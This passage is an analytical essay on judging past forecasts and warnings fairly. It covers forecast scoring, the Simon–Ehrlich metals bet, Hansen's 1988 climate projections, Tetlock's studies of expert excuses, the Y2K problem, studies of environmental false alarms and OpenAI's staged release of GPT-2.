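Most historians rely on dated documents instead. They have strong reason to, given how people misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's journeys. McDonald's letter of December 1985 shows something a historian might not learn by interviewing the people who opposed the launch. But dated documents protect only against faulty memory, and a historian who knows the outcome can still pick out the memos that fit it.

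People at the time were not good at picking out the important documents either. In *Predicting History* (2019), Joseph Risi and colleagues studied a large archive of declassified cables that American diplomats sent in the 1970s. They measured later importance by whether government historians had chosen a cable for the official published record of US foreign policy, which includes only a small share of the cables. The importance diplomats gave a cable when they sent it poorly predicted whether historians would choose it. Computer models trained on the archive identified some of the chosen cables, but they missed many others and flagged many that the historians had passed over.

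The historians who made the selection knew what had happened since, so hindsight may have influenced their choices too. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about blaming people who overlooked a warning. Boisjoly's July memo stands out today because accounts of the accident quote it by itself. Thiokol's managers received it among other papers and could not have known which ones a commission would later print.

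In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) recommend that historians state what unseen evidence will show before anyone examines it, a practice they call retrodiction. They point out that historians already do this without saying so. For example, one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had ceased to be an issue by 1940. Records from both countries later showed that the debts continued to cause diplomatic tension for decades.

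They suggest several ways to make such claims testable. Historians could end an article with specific predictions and their confidence in each, as two political scientists did in 2000 about what the Soviet archives would reveal. They could also publish predictions before visiting an archive, or check the guesses in old books against documents released since. The most ambitious suggestion is a tournament, in which organisers who have seen some newly released documents ask many historians to predict their contents. This would produce enough predictions to show whether some historians or methods do better than others, which a handful of predictions in one article can't do.

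Retrodiction directly addresses one form of hindsight bias, because a historian who has published a prediction can't later claim to have known the answer all along. It helps less with the others. Someone who predicts the contents of a Soviet file still knows that the Soviet Union collapsed, and may still think its leaders should have seen it coming. Some predictions will remain untested because the records were destroyed or never existed. Gill and colleagues argue for their proposal but report no results, and they warn against expecting historians to be accurate. When social scientists forecast social trends in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, they did no better than ordinary Americans.

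Even so, a historian can try it with little effort, perhaps starting with Boisjoly's list of September 1985. Before looking for the list, they could write down how confident they are that it includes a request for the temperatures at earlier launches. If it does, Tufte's criticism of the engineers becomes harder to defend. If it doesn't, the outcome may have affected Boisjoly's memory too.

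## Scoring forecasts and separating judgement from luck

A historian can compare forecasters' dated predictions using the logarithmic score, which is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one engineer gave an event a 70% chance, another gave it 40%, and it happened. The first engineer did better, and the difference between their scores measures how much better.

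Two engineers, Adams and Brook, give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 respectively. If the event happens, Adams scores log₂ 0.7, or −0.51, and Brook scores log₂ 0.4, or −1.32. A score nearer zero is better, so Adams leads by log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.8 bits. Each bit doubles the odds that the leader's figure is the correct one, so 0.8 bits multiplies them by 1.75. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be correct should now be about 64% confident in Adams's. If the event doesn't happen, Brook leads by log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.3), which is exactly one bit.

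A simpler score, such as the probability given to the outcome that occurred, would reward exaggeration. Forecasters who believe that an event has a 60% chance would expect to average 0.52 points by saying so (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 0.60 by claiming to be certain. With the logarithmic score, their expected score is highest when they state the probability they believe. Anyone who had called an event on Nixon's journeys impossible would have scored minus infinity if it happened.

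A better score on one question does not show better judgement. Suppose Adams forecast 70%, Brook forecast 40%, and the true chance was 40%. Adams will still outscore Brook 40% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, Brook leads by 1 bit when the event doesn't happen and trails by 0.81 bits when it does, for an average lead of about 0.28 bits per question (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.81). It takes many questions to distinguish a lead that small from luck.

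| Unrelated questions of this kind | Chance that Adams is still ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 50 | 2% |

In the valve case, Keller's 60% forecast scored log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, higher than Marsh's 20%. Inspecting the other 30 valves from the same casting batch adds less evidence than it seems to, because one bad casting may explain all the cracks. Scoring the 30 valves as separate questions would count that cause many times.

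### The bet on five metals

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that the world's population was outgrowing its food and resources. The economist Julian Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive, and let his opponent choose the materials and the end date.

Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket was worth more than $1,000 ten years later, after inflation, and they would pay him if it was worth less. All five metals fell in real terms, and tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88 even before adjusting for inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

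The bet became a standard anecdote in environmental economics textbooks, and some commentators treat it as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. The bet was weak evidence even about the two men's forecasts. Neither stated a probability, but if each was 75% confident of winning, the result favoured Simon by log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or 1.6 bits, the same advantage that Keller got from the valve. Simon made another bet in 1996 that timber would be cheaper in five years, and paid up the next year after the price had risen.

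Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) conclude in *Luck or skill?* that Simon was lucky to win the 1980 bet against Ehrlich. They reran the bet for every ten-year window from 1900–1910 to 1998–2008, starting each window with equal amounts of money in the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 windows, and the decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for him. He would also have won 59.5% of the 84 windows that lasted 25 years.

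Their figures make the case look stronger than it is, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years and the data therefore contain only about ten separate decades. A fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten tosses about 38% of the time. In a 2005 article that Kiel and colleagues quote, McClintick and Emmett looked at separate decades and found that Simon would have won five out of ten by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century.

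The average return is even more sensitive to which years are included. In the published paper, Ehrlich's side earns an average of 12.8% per window. *Luck or Skill?*, the working paper by Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), had data only to 2007 and put the figure at 10.5%. If nothing else in the data changed, the one added window, 1998–2008, must have returned roughly 240%. The winner also depends on the dates chosen. The investor Jeremy Grantham, writing in 2011 after that boom, pointed out that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 until then. The economist Mark Perry found that Simon would have won again between 1990 and 2000.

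The terms also favoured Ehrlich whenever prices swung widely. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $400 split equally between them becomes $500, although the two changes seem to cancel out. This may partly explain why Ehrlich would have won in most of the windows even though the basket lost value over the century.

*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells something borrowed and must later buy it back at the new price. Simon's possible losses had no limit, while his opponents could lose at most $1,000. If the basket had tripled in value, for example, he would have owed $2,000. Emmett and Grabowski argue that Simon should have bet against as many resources as possible, because a broad basket depends less on luck. They separate the quality of each man's decisions from the result by judging his choices on the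 information available in 1980. Kiel and colleagues can't do this with their win rate, because it includes 28 years of prices after the bet began.

### What the bet left out

The bet tested whether five metals would cost more in 1990 than in 1980, after inflation. As Kiel and colleagues point out, metal prices also depend on the business cycle, cartels, speculation and political trouble in the countries that mine them. If the price of such a basket rose in 60% of decades when resources were growing scarcer and in 45% of decades when they were not, a fall would favour the optimists by only log₂(0.55 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.5 bits. The bet could therefore have been good evidence of which man was better at forecasting metal prices but weak evidence about scarcity.

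The bet also left out most of what Ehrlich had warned about, including hunger. He later wrote that he and his colleagues considered renewable resources a more important sign of the planet's condition than metals, but had accepted the bet anyway. This is a reasonable point about what the bet measured, though it would be more convincing if he had made it publicly in 1980. Ehrlich's side later called bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future", in a statement that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?*. Caplan replies that bets are a very good way to make people tone down their rhetoric.

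In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 more bets, at $1,000 each, on trends they expected to get worse by 2004. They predicted, for example, higher temperatures and less firewood per person in developing countries. Simon refused them all on the grounds that they were not really about human welfare, according to *Truth Serum*, another of Caplan's essays. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and is offered a bet on the condition of the track. Pierre Desrochers and his colleagues later worked out that Simon would have lost 11 of the 15.

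Simon's objection was sound, but it also applies to his own bet, because the price of tungsten measures human welfare no more directly than the supply of firewood does. Each man was willing to bet on the indirect measures that he expected to move in his favour.

### Hansen's three scenarios

Some forecasts depend on assumptions about things the forecaster has no special ability to predict. In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies published projections of global warming from a computer model, and Hansen presented them to a US Senate committee. The model calculated how the climate would respond to greenhouse gases, but the researchers had to assume how much gas people would emit.

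Hansen's team therefore ran the model with three scenarios. They wrote that emissions in Scenario A "must eventually be on the high side of reality" and called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Scenario C assumed drastic emissions cuts. By 2017 the world had warmed less than in A or B and more than in C. Critics, including Patrick Michaels and Ryan Maue in a 2018 Wall Street Journal article, said the model had predicted too much warming.

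The projected warming could have been too high because the model was too sensitive to greenhouse gases, or because Hansen's team overestimated how much of those gases there would be. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues set out to separate the two errors in Hansen's projections and others published since 1970. One of the four authors, Gavin Schmidt, works at the institute where Hansen built his model, so the institute's reputation was partly at stake.

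Their method relies on radiative forcing, which is the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, in watts per square metre. More carbon dioxide means more forcing. For each projection they worked out how much the temperature rose for each unit of forcing, and did the same for the real world. They then scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

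implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ ΔF

TCR is the transient climate response, the warming expected by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they took to be 3.7 watts per square metre. They calculated ΔT ÷ ΔF by fitting a line through all the years rather than just the first and last.

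Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 extra watts per square metre, and the world warmed by 0.6°C from 1 extra watt per square metre. The projected warming was 50% too high. But in both cases the warming was 0.6°C per watt, which is about 2.2°C for the 3.7 watts per square metre that doubling CO2 would add. The model's response was therefore right, and all the error came from the assumed emissions.

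Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections with five temperature records and 1,000 estimates of the real forcing. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

| Compared with observations | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 10 | 14 |
| Too high | 4 | 2 |
| Too low | 3 | 1 |

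They also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and below 0 for a projection that does worse than assuming no warming.

| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
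| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Of the 17 projections, eight scored better after the adjustment, eight scored worse and one stayed the same. Mitchell's projection from 1970 matched the temperature record almost perfectly, but for the wrong reasons. Several early models left out the slow warming of the deep ocean, which made them respond too strongly to forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. A historian who looked only at the temperatures would have given Mitchell's model more credit than it deserved.

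### How much the adjustment explains

Hansen's Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the real forcing, mainly because of methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). The warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21% too high (1.54 ÷ 1.27), so the emissions explain only about half of the error.

Some of the remaining 21% arises because models report air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature for the oceans, and water warms a little more slowly than air. Hausfather and colleagues say this makes the models look about 7% too warm. They call Scenario B consistent with observations because the rest is within the uncertainty of the data, but that doesn't show that the model's response was exactly right.

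The method fails for Scenario C, in which forcing stays roughly constant after 2000. The oceans take decades to respond fully to earlier forcing, so the projected temperature can keep rising, and dividing that warming by the small change in forcing gives too high a figure. RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, adds that it isn't obvious how to make the correction at all, because some kinds of forcing warm the planet more than others and nobody knows the real forcing precisely. Most of the uncertainty about real forcing comes from aerosols, fine particles in the air.

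The economist Ross McKitrick (2020), who has made the most detailed criticism, argues that luck made Hansen's projections look better than they were. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet in 1992, near the start of the 1988–2017 period, which made the later warming look steeper. When he removed the effects of eruptions and of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, the observed trend fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, compared with 0.28°C in Scenario B.

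Anyone who adjusts for unexpected emissions should be willing to adjust for an unexpected volcano too, but McKitrick's version has problems. He says models do not include such eruptions in their forecasts, but Hausfather and colleagues note that Scenarios B and C did include volcanic events. Removing the real eruption from the observations while leaving an imaginary one in the projection makes the comparison unfair. He also appears to have estimated the effects of eruptions and El Niño without allowing for a warming trend at the same time, so his calculation may have attributed some of the warming to the planet's recovery from Pinatubo.

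His other main objection is that, because forcing drifts steadily upwards, fitting a line between it and another series can make the result look more precise than it is. McKitrick compared year-to-year changes instead. The estimates for the models still did not differ significantly from the observed ones, but the uncertainty was so large that the observations were compatible with either no response to forcing or an implausibly strong one. He concludes that the records are too short to test the models, but admits that his method discards much of the information in the data, which makes wide uncertainty ranges likely.

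If McKitrick is right about the statistics, a model could pass the test simply because the test was weak. Some of the figures from Hausfather and colleagues also suggest this. The adjusted skill of the projection in the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could be anything from −0.13 to 0.98. The longer records are more informative, and the range for Scenario B is 0.41 to 0.98. Hansen's model seems to have been roughly right about how strongly the climate responds, though it may have been somewhat too sensitive. The comparison has become standard, and the figure *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* in the IPCC's sixth assessment report shows projections against both time and forcing.

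### When an adjustment is fair

A forecast of the form "if X happens, then Y" can be scored directly only if X happens. Emissions did not follow Scenario B, so a bookmaker would cancel a bet on it and return the stakes. Hausfather and colleagues could still score the Scenario B forecast by assuming that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, an assumption that works for Scenarios A and B but not for C.

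Several facts make the adjustment fair in Hansen's case. He published his assumptions along with his results, so nobody had to rely on his later account of them. Other people estimated the real forcing. Emissions depend on politics, technology and economic growth, which a model of the atmosphere isn't meant to predict. And Hausfather and colleagues applied the same correction to every projection, even when it made the projection look worse.

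Using the adjustment to claim that Hansen forecast the temperature well would be making an excuse. A senator who wanted to know in 1988 how warm the world would be in 2017 needed a good forecast of emissions as well as good physics, and Scenario B was about 54% too high. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It’s Cracked up to Be*, Michaels points out that Hansen had called Scenario A "Business As Usual". Scenario A's forcing grew 97% faster than the real forcing, so that label was a poor forecast, even though Hansen's paper described B as more plausible. McKitrick likewise complains that IPCC reports kept describing their highest emission paths as business as usual while actual emissions stayed near the bottom of the range. A history should report both results, starting with the error in the temperature forecast, because most readers will take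 "the prediction" to mean that forecast.

Ehrlich could not fairly have asked for a similar adjustment in 1990 on the grounds that metal prices would have risen if demand had been stronger. Anyone who forecasts prices has to allow for demand, and the bet he made in 1980 set no condition about it.

### The excuses Tetlock collected

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from experts on world politics in the 1980s, and went back to them once the outcomes were known. In 1988, for example, he asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, Caplan's summary of a 1999 paper by Tetlock, reports that experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, someone who says 80% and is right 45% of the time scores an average of 0.42 bits worse per question than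 someone who always says 50%.

Experts whose forecasts had gone wrong kept nearly as much confidence in their understanding of politics as those whose forecasts had come true. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a later book chapter with the same title as the 1999 paper, calls their explanations for the errors belief-system defences.

A common defence among experts whose forecasts failed was that they had been almost right. Those who had expected Soviet communism to survive could point to the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, which might have saved it. Others said that only the timing was off. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists this defence and bad luck among those in Tetlock's 2005 book. Some said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to err on the side of caution. Others decided that nobody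 can predict politics, which was inconsistent with how certain they had been.

Any of these defences can be true. The coup against Gorbachev might have succeeded, and Rosenblatt was right about what neural networks would do but wrong about how soon. A historian can't reject a defence just because it suits the person offering it, and needs some way to tell good defences from bad ones.

The best check on a forecaster's defence is whether they would accept it from an opponent. Tetlock's experts mostly did not apply the same standard to others. Caplan notes that they often said they were almost right after a wrong forecast but rarely admitted they were almost wrong after a correct one. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins's review of the 2005 book, adds that almost nobody used the near-miss excuse on behalf of other people. In another of Tetlock's studies, experts judged invented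 research findings and looked hard for flaws only when the findings contradicted their own views.

A defence also needs evidence that is independent of the theory that failed. If an expert says the coup nearly succeeded because communism was strong, a historian would want evidence about the coup itself, such as which army units refused their orders. If the defence passes both checks, the historian should use it to rescore everyone's forecasts, including the successful ones, and see whether the ranking changes.

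| Defence | Legitimate if | Evasion if |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost right" | Independent evidence shows that the outcome was close, and the forecaster grants that their own successes may have been close too | Only failed forecasts get the benefit |
| "Only the timing was off" | The original forecast gave a range of dates, or the forecaster accepts the loss and names a new date | The new forecast has no date |
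| "The right mistake" | It defends an action, and the costs were known beforehand | It defends a probability |
| "My assumption failed" | The forecaster stated the assumption in advance and others can measure it | The assumption appears only after the failure |
| "Nobody can predict this" | The forecaster gave probabilities close to 50% | The forecaster claimed to be nearly certain |

"The right mistake" causes the most confusion because it is often used to defend a forecast when it only justifies the advice. Marsh would have been right to recommend a spare valve even if the first one had lasted all year, but he didn't need to raise his estimate from 20% to 90% to justify it. A forecaster who exaggerates a danger to get people to act has given a bad forecast, even if the advice was good, and should lose points for it.

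The defence that "only the timing was off" can also earn a forecaster partial credit, but only if they recorded a second forecast with a later deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an event will happen within ten years, a rival gives 30%, and it happens in year twelve. The rival wins the ten-year question by log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.1), or 2.8 bits. If the forecaster had also given a 95% chance that it would happen within 20 years, against the rival's 40%, the forecaster would recover log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.4), or 1.2 bits, of that deficit.

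Tetlock's worst-scoring experts were mainly "hedgehogs", his name for people who explain most things by one big idea, as opposed to "foxes", who draw on many. The hedgehogs said their mistakes had been the right ones to make, so Tetlock tried several ways of adjusting the scores in their favour. According to Collins, none of these adjustments closed the gap with the foxes.

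## Judging warnings that people acted on

A forecaster whose predicted disaster never arrives can also argue that people listened. A self-defeating warning prompts the action that prevents the harm it predicted. To a historian, a successful one looks like a false alarm, because both leave a record of a warning, a lot of spending and no disaster.

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, there are three possible explanations. There may never have been any danger. The danger may have been real, and the precautions averted it. Or the danger may have been real and the precautions did little, but everyone was lucky. Challenger, for example, would probably have survived if the risk of launching that morning was about 13%.

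When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the outcome is weak evidence about whether the warning was right, and the more effective the precaution, the weaker the evidence. Suppose an inspector tells a plant manager that a valve is cracked, and the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the inspector is right. A cracked valve has an 80% chance of failing within a year at full pressure and an 8% chance at reduced pressure, while a sound valve never fails. The manager reduces the pressure, and the valve holds for a year. This was certain to happen if the valve was sound and 92% likely if it was cracked, so the manager's confidence in the crack should fall only to 48%. If the valve had held for a year at full pressure, that confidence should have fallen to 17%.

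The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who ignored the warning. If other plants kept similar valves at full pressure and none failed, there was probably little danger. If many failed, the precaution probably worked. Comparing many separate plants helps because one dangerous valve may survive by luck, but a large number rarely all will. The manager can also take the valve out and look for the crack, although finding one doesn't show that it would have caused a failure.

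### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits. A program that stored years this way could mistake 2000 for 1900. It might calculate that a loan made in 1998 and due in 2000 had a term of minus 98 years.

The danger to old business software was plausible, but the warnings went much further. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes how people extended a claim about mainframes to personal computers and then to lifts, safes and vehicles. Before the date change, The New York Review of Books said that about 50 billion microchips were built into medical devices, industrial controls, transport and other equipment, and that it was nearly impossible to find out how many would cause trouble. Some forecasters expected severe economic damage, and a minority stored food and water for the collapse of society. John Koskinen, who coordinated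 the American government's response, said soon after the date change that the world as we knew it would have ended if work on the problem had stopped around 1998.

Quiggin cites an estimate that governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion worldwide on the Y2K problem. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts the cost at nearly £400 billion, then more than $600 billion. Both figures are rough. Quiggin suspects that Australia's official estimate of A$12 billion was too high, because the federal government spent only about A$0.5 billion even though it was more systematic than most.

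Very little failed on 1 January 2000. Australia and New Zealand reported nothing worse than bus ticket machines that printed the wrong date. Scientific American mentions trains that stopped for a few minutes, and The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that was out of action for a few days.

Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, argues that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence is that countries and firms that prepared little also had few problems. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Eastern European countries did almost nothing. In the United States, surveys had found that many of the country's 23 million small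 businesses weren't ready. None of these places had serious trouble. Quiggin concludes that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and otherwise waited to see what broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. The CFO's article makes this argument about developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe. Quiggin accepts that it might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, because the fault was most common in old programs.

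Another reply is that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. When a software company corrected a product, its Italian customers could install the correction too. Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and asks why Australia didn't also wait and borrow the corrections. That is a good question about Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to correct the shared software first. His comparison therefore shows that many users overspent, but it is much weaker evidence about the companies that wrote the programs.

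There is also good evidence that the faults were real. In surveys taken before the date change, over 70% of companies said they had already had such faults, according to the final report of the American government's Year 2000 council, which Quiggin quotes. The public had heard of almost none of them because the companies had fixed them quickly. The council saw this as a reason small businesses reported so few failures. But Quiggin points out that if companies could repair these faults without anyone noticing, most could have waited for the faults to appear before fixing them.

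In *Rankin On Thursday*, the New Zealand columnist Rankin argues that one example is enough to prove that the problem existed, and cites The Gambia, which he says had major problems on the night. One example is enough to prove that, but nobody serious denied that some programs would go wrong. The dispute was about how many would, and how badly.

The three explanations fit different parts of the warning. The fear that embedded chips would fail together and bring down power and transport was probably mistaken, because unprepared countries had such chips too and did not suffer these failures. Repairs to old financial software probably did prevent some trouble, and Quiggin concedes that the work prevented "some relatively minor problems". Chance explains little, because thousands of organisations in dozens of countries would all have had to be lucky on the same night.

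Quiggin also claims that people could have known this in advance. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of the failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year, which meant 2000 would bring about twice as many. But nobody reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, even though some badly prepared organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, so Gartner's estimate implied that there would be none in 2000 either. Quiggin isn't relying on hindsight, since he had published an article called "Y2K bug may never bite" in September 1999. However, he is judging a dispute in which he took part. He also says the evidence became decisive in mid-1999, and by then organisations had presumably already spent or committed much of the money.

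Few people had any reason to find out who was right. Managers who planned to repair systems only when they failed risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke, while those who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing did. Australia's only official review ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. An organisation could have learned a lot by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and watching what happened.

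### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of hazards, such as asbestos, where people had been slow to act on early warnings. Its editors also looked for false alarms, where precautions had proved unnecessary, and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but they found none they considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that they named the year 2000 computer bug as a possibility for later study.

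In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second report, Hansen and Tickner examined the question in health and the environment, so their cases do not include the computer bug. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of publications. They then checked each case against scientific reviews, starting with those by international bodies.

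A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Four cases met this definition.

| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
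| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their criteria made this result more likely. The 32 undecided cases do not count as false alarms, but nobody has shown that those warnings were right. Of the 32 cases that they did class as either real risks or false alarms, four, or one in eight, were false alarms.

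The rule that regulators must have acted on a warning is reasonable in a study of regulation, but a historian of warnings can't use it. The warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, since large studies found no link, and it did harm by discouraging parents from vaccinating their children. It doesn't count as one of the four because health agencies didn't act on it.

A warning could also be badly exaggerated and still be classed as a real risk. Critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. Hansen and Tickner class it as real because it had damaged certain sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. That damage refutes the claim that acid rain was harmless, but it doesn't show whether the original alarm was proportionate.

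The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a stronger objection to an earlier version of the study. He argued that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as known causes, so its criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and they list all 88 so that others can try.

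The cases came from complaints, not from a sample of regulations, so neither four in 88 nor one in eight can be taken as the share of all regulations that were unnecessary. The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms are poor evidence that false alarms are common, because critics of regulation had included second-hand smoke and lung cancer, damage to the ozone layer and global warming in them.

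Two of the four accepted cases show why it helps to separate the possible explanations. In January 1976 a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919 made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine, because reports linked it to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths. The virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccinating a fifth of Americans could not have kept it out of every other country, so the programme did not avert an epidemic.

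Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists believed and how many people might have died. But one member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea, though its members may have rejected it privately because distributing the vaccine would take too long. A historian can criticise that omission without relying on the fact that the epidemic never came.

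In the other case, American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because they expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to return. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed. The warning was a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition, but the outcome looks more like good luck than a mistaken warning.

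### The warnings nobody remembers

People who write about ignored warnings collect the ones that came true, just as people who complain about over-regulation collect the ones that came to nothing. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors of the 2001 report asked each author when the first credible scientific warning had appeared. For a proven hazard such as asbestos, an author who searches the archives will usually find one. Nobody makes the same search for substances that turned out to be harmless, so readers don't learn how many equally credible warnings were wrong.

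Suppose experts and campaigners issue 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are true. Because disasters attract attention, historians later write about 80 of the true warnings but only 18 of the 900 false ones. Someone who reads all these histories will find that 80 of the 98 warnings they describe, or 82%, were true, although only 10% of all the warnings were.

The same selection can make irrelevant features look important. If officials had dismissed 60% of the true warnings and 60% of the false ones, a dismissal would be no evidence of whether a warning was true. But a reader of these histories would read about 48 people whom officials had wrongly dismissed and only about 11 whom they had rightly dismissed, and might conclude that being dismissed by officials is a sign of being right. The reader would never hear of the other 529 or so false warnings that officials had dismissed.

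One remedy is to start from a list that somebody else made before most of the answers were known. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur, describes how he took 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971 from a list that Edward Lawless had published in 1977. Drawing on a generation of further research, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not.

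Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were valid more often than warnings from a government agent or a campaign group. The amount of publicity made no difference. These patterns rest on only 31 cases, all prominent enough to have become controversies. Important exceptions include Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, which she wrote as a journalist and a citizen.

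Even with a fair list of warnings, the verdicts depend on the standard of proof. In 1959, weedkiller on cranberries alarmed American shoppers. The review of Mazur's book calls the scare a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner list it as a case where the evidence is still uncertain.

### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a passage for a page or more in fairly convincing prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts.

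OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could build a similar model, and it hoped mainly to gain time for discussion. The public argument was less cautious. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an open letter asking the company to release the model, describes a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". According to VentureBeat, critics including François Chollet, the creator of a widely used programming library for neural networks, called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt.

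OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In its August report, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. It also described a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Futurism wrote that OpenAI "may have overstated the threat".

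The full GPT-2 model was not public between February and November, so withholding it could explain the lack of misuse in those months. But from August anyone could use a version half its size, whose text readers rated almost as credible (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91). If GPT-2 had been very useful to spammers or propagandists, some of them would probably have used that version. This evidence is limited, because spammers don't usually reveal how they wrote their messages, and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Still, it suggests that GPT-2 posed little danger, and there is no sign that the delay prevented any harm.

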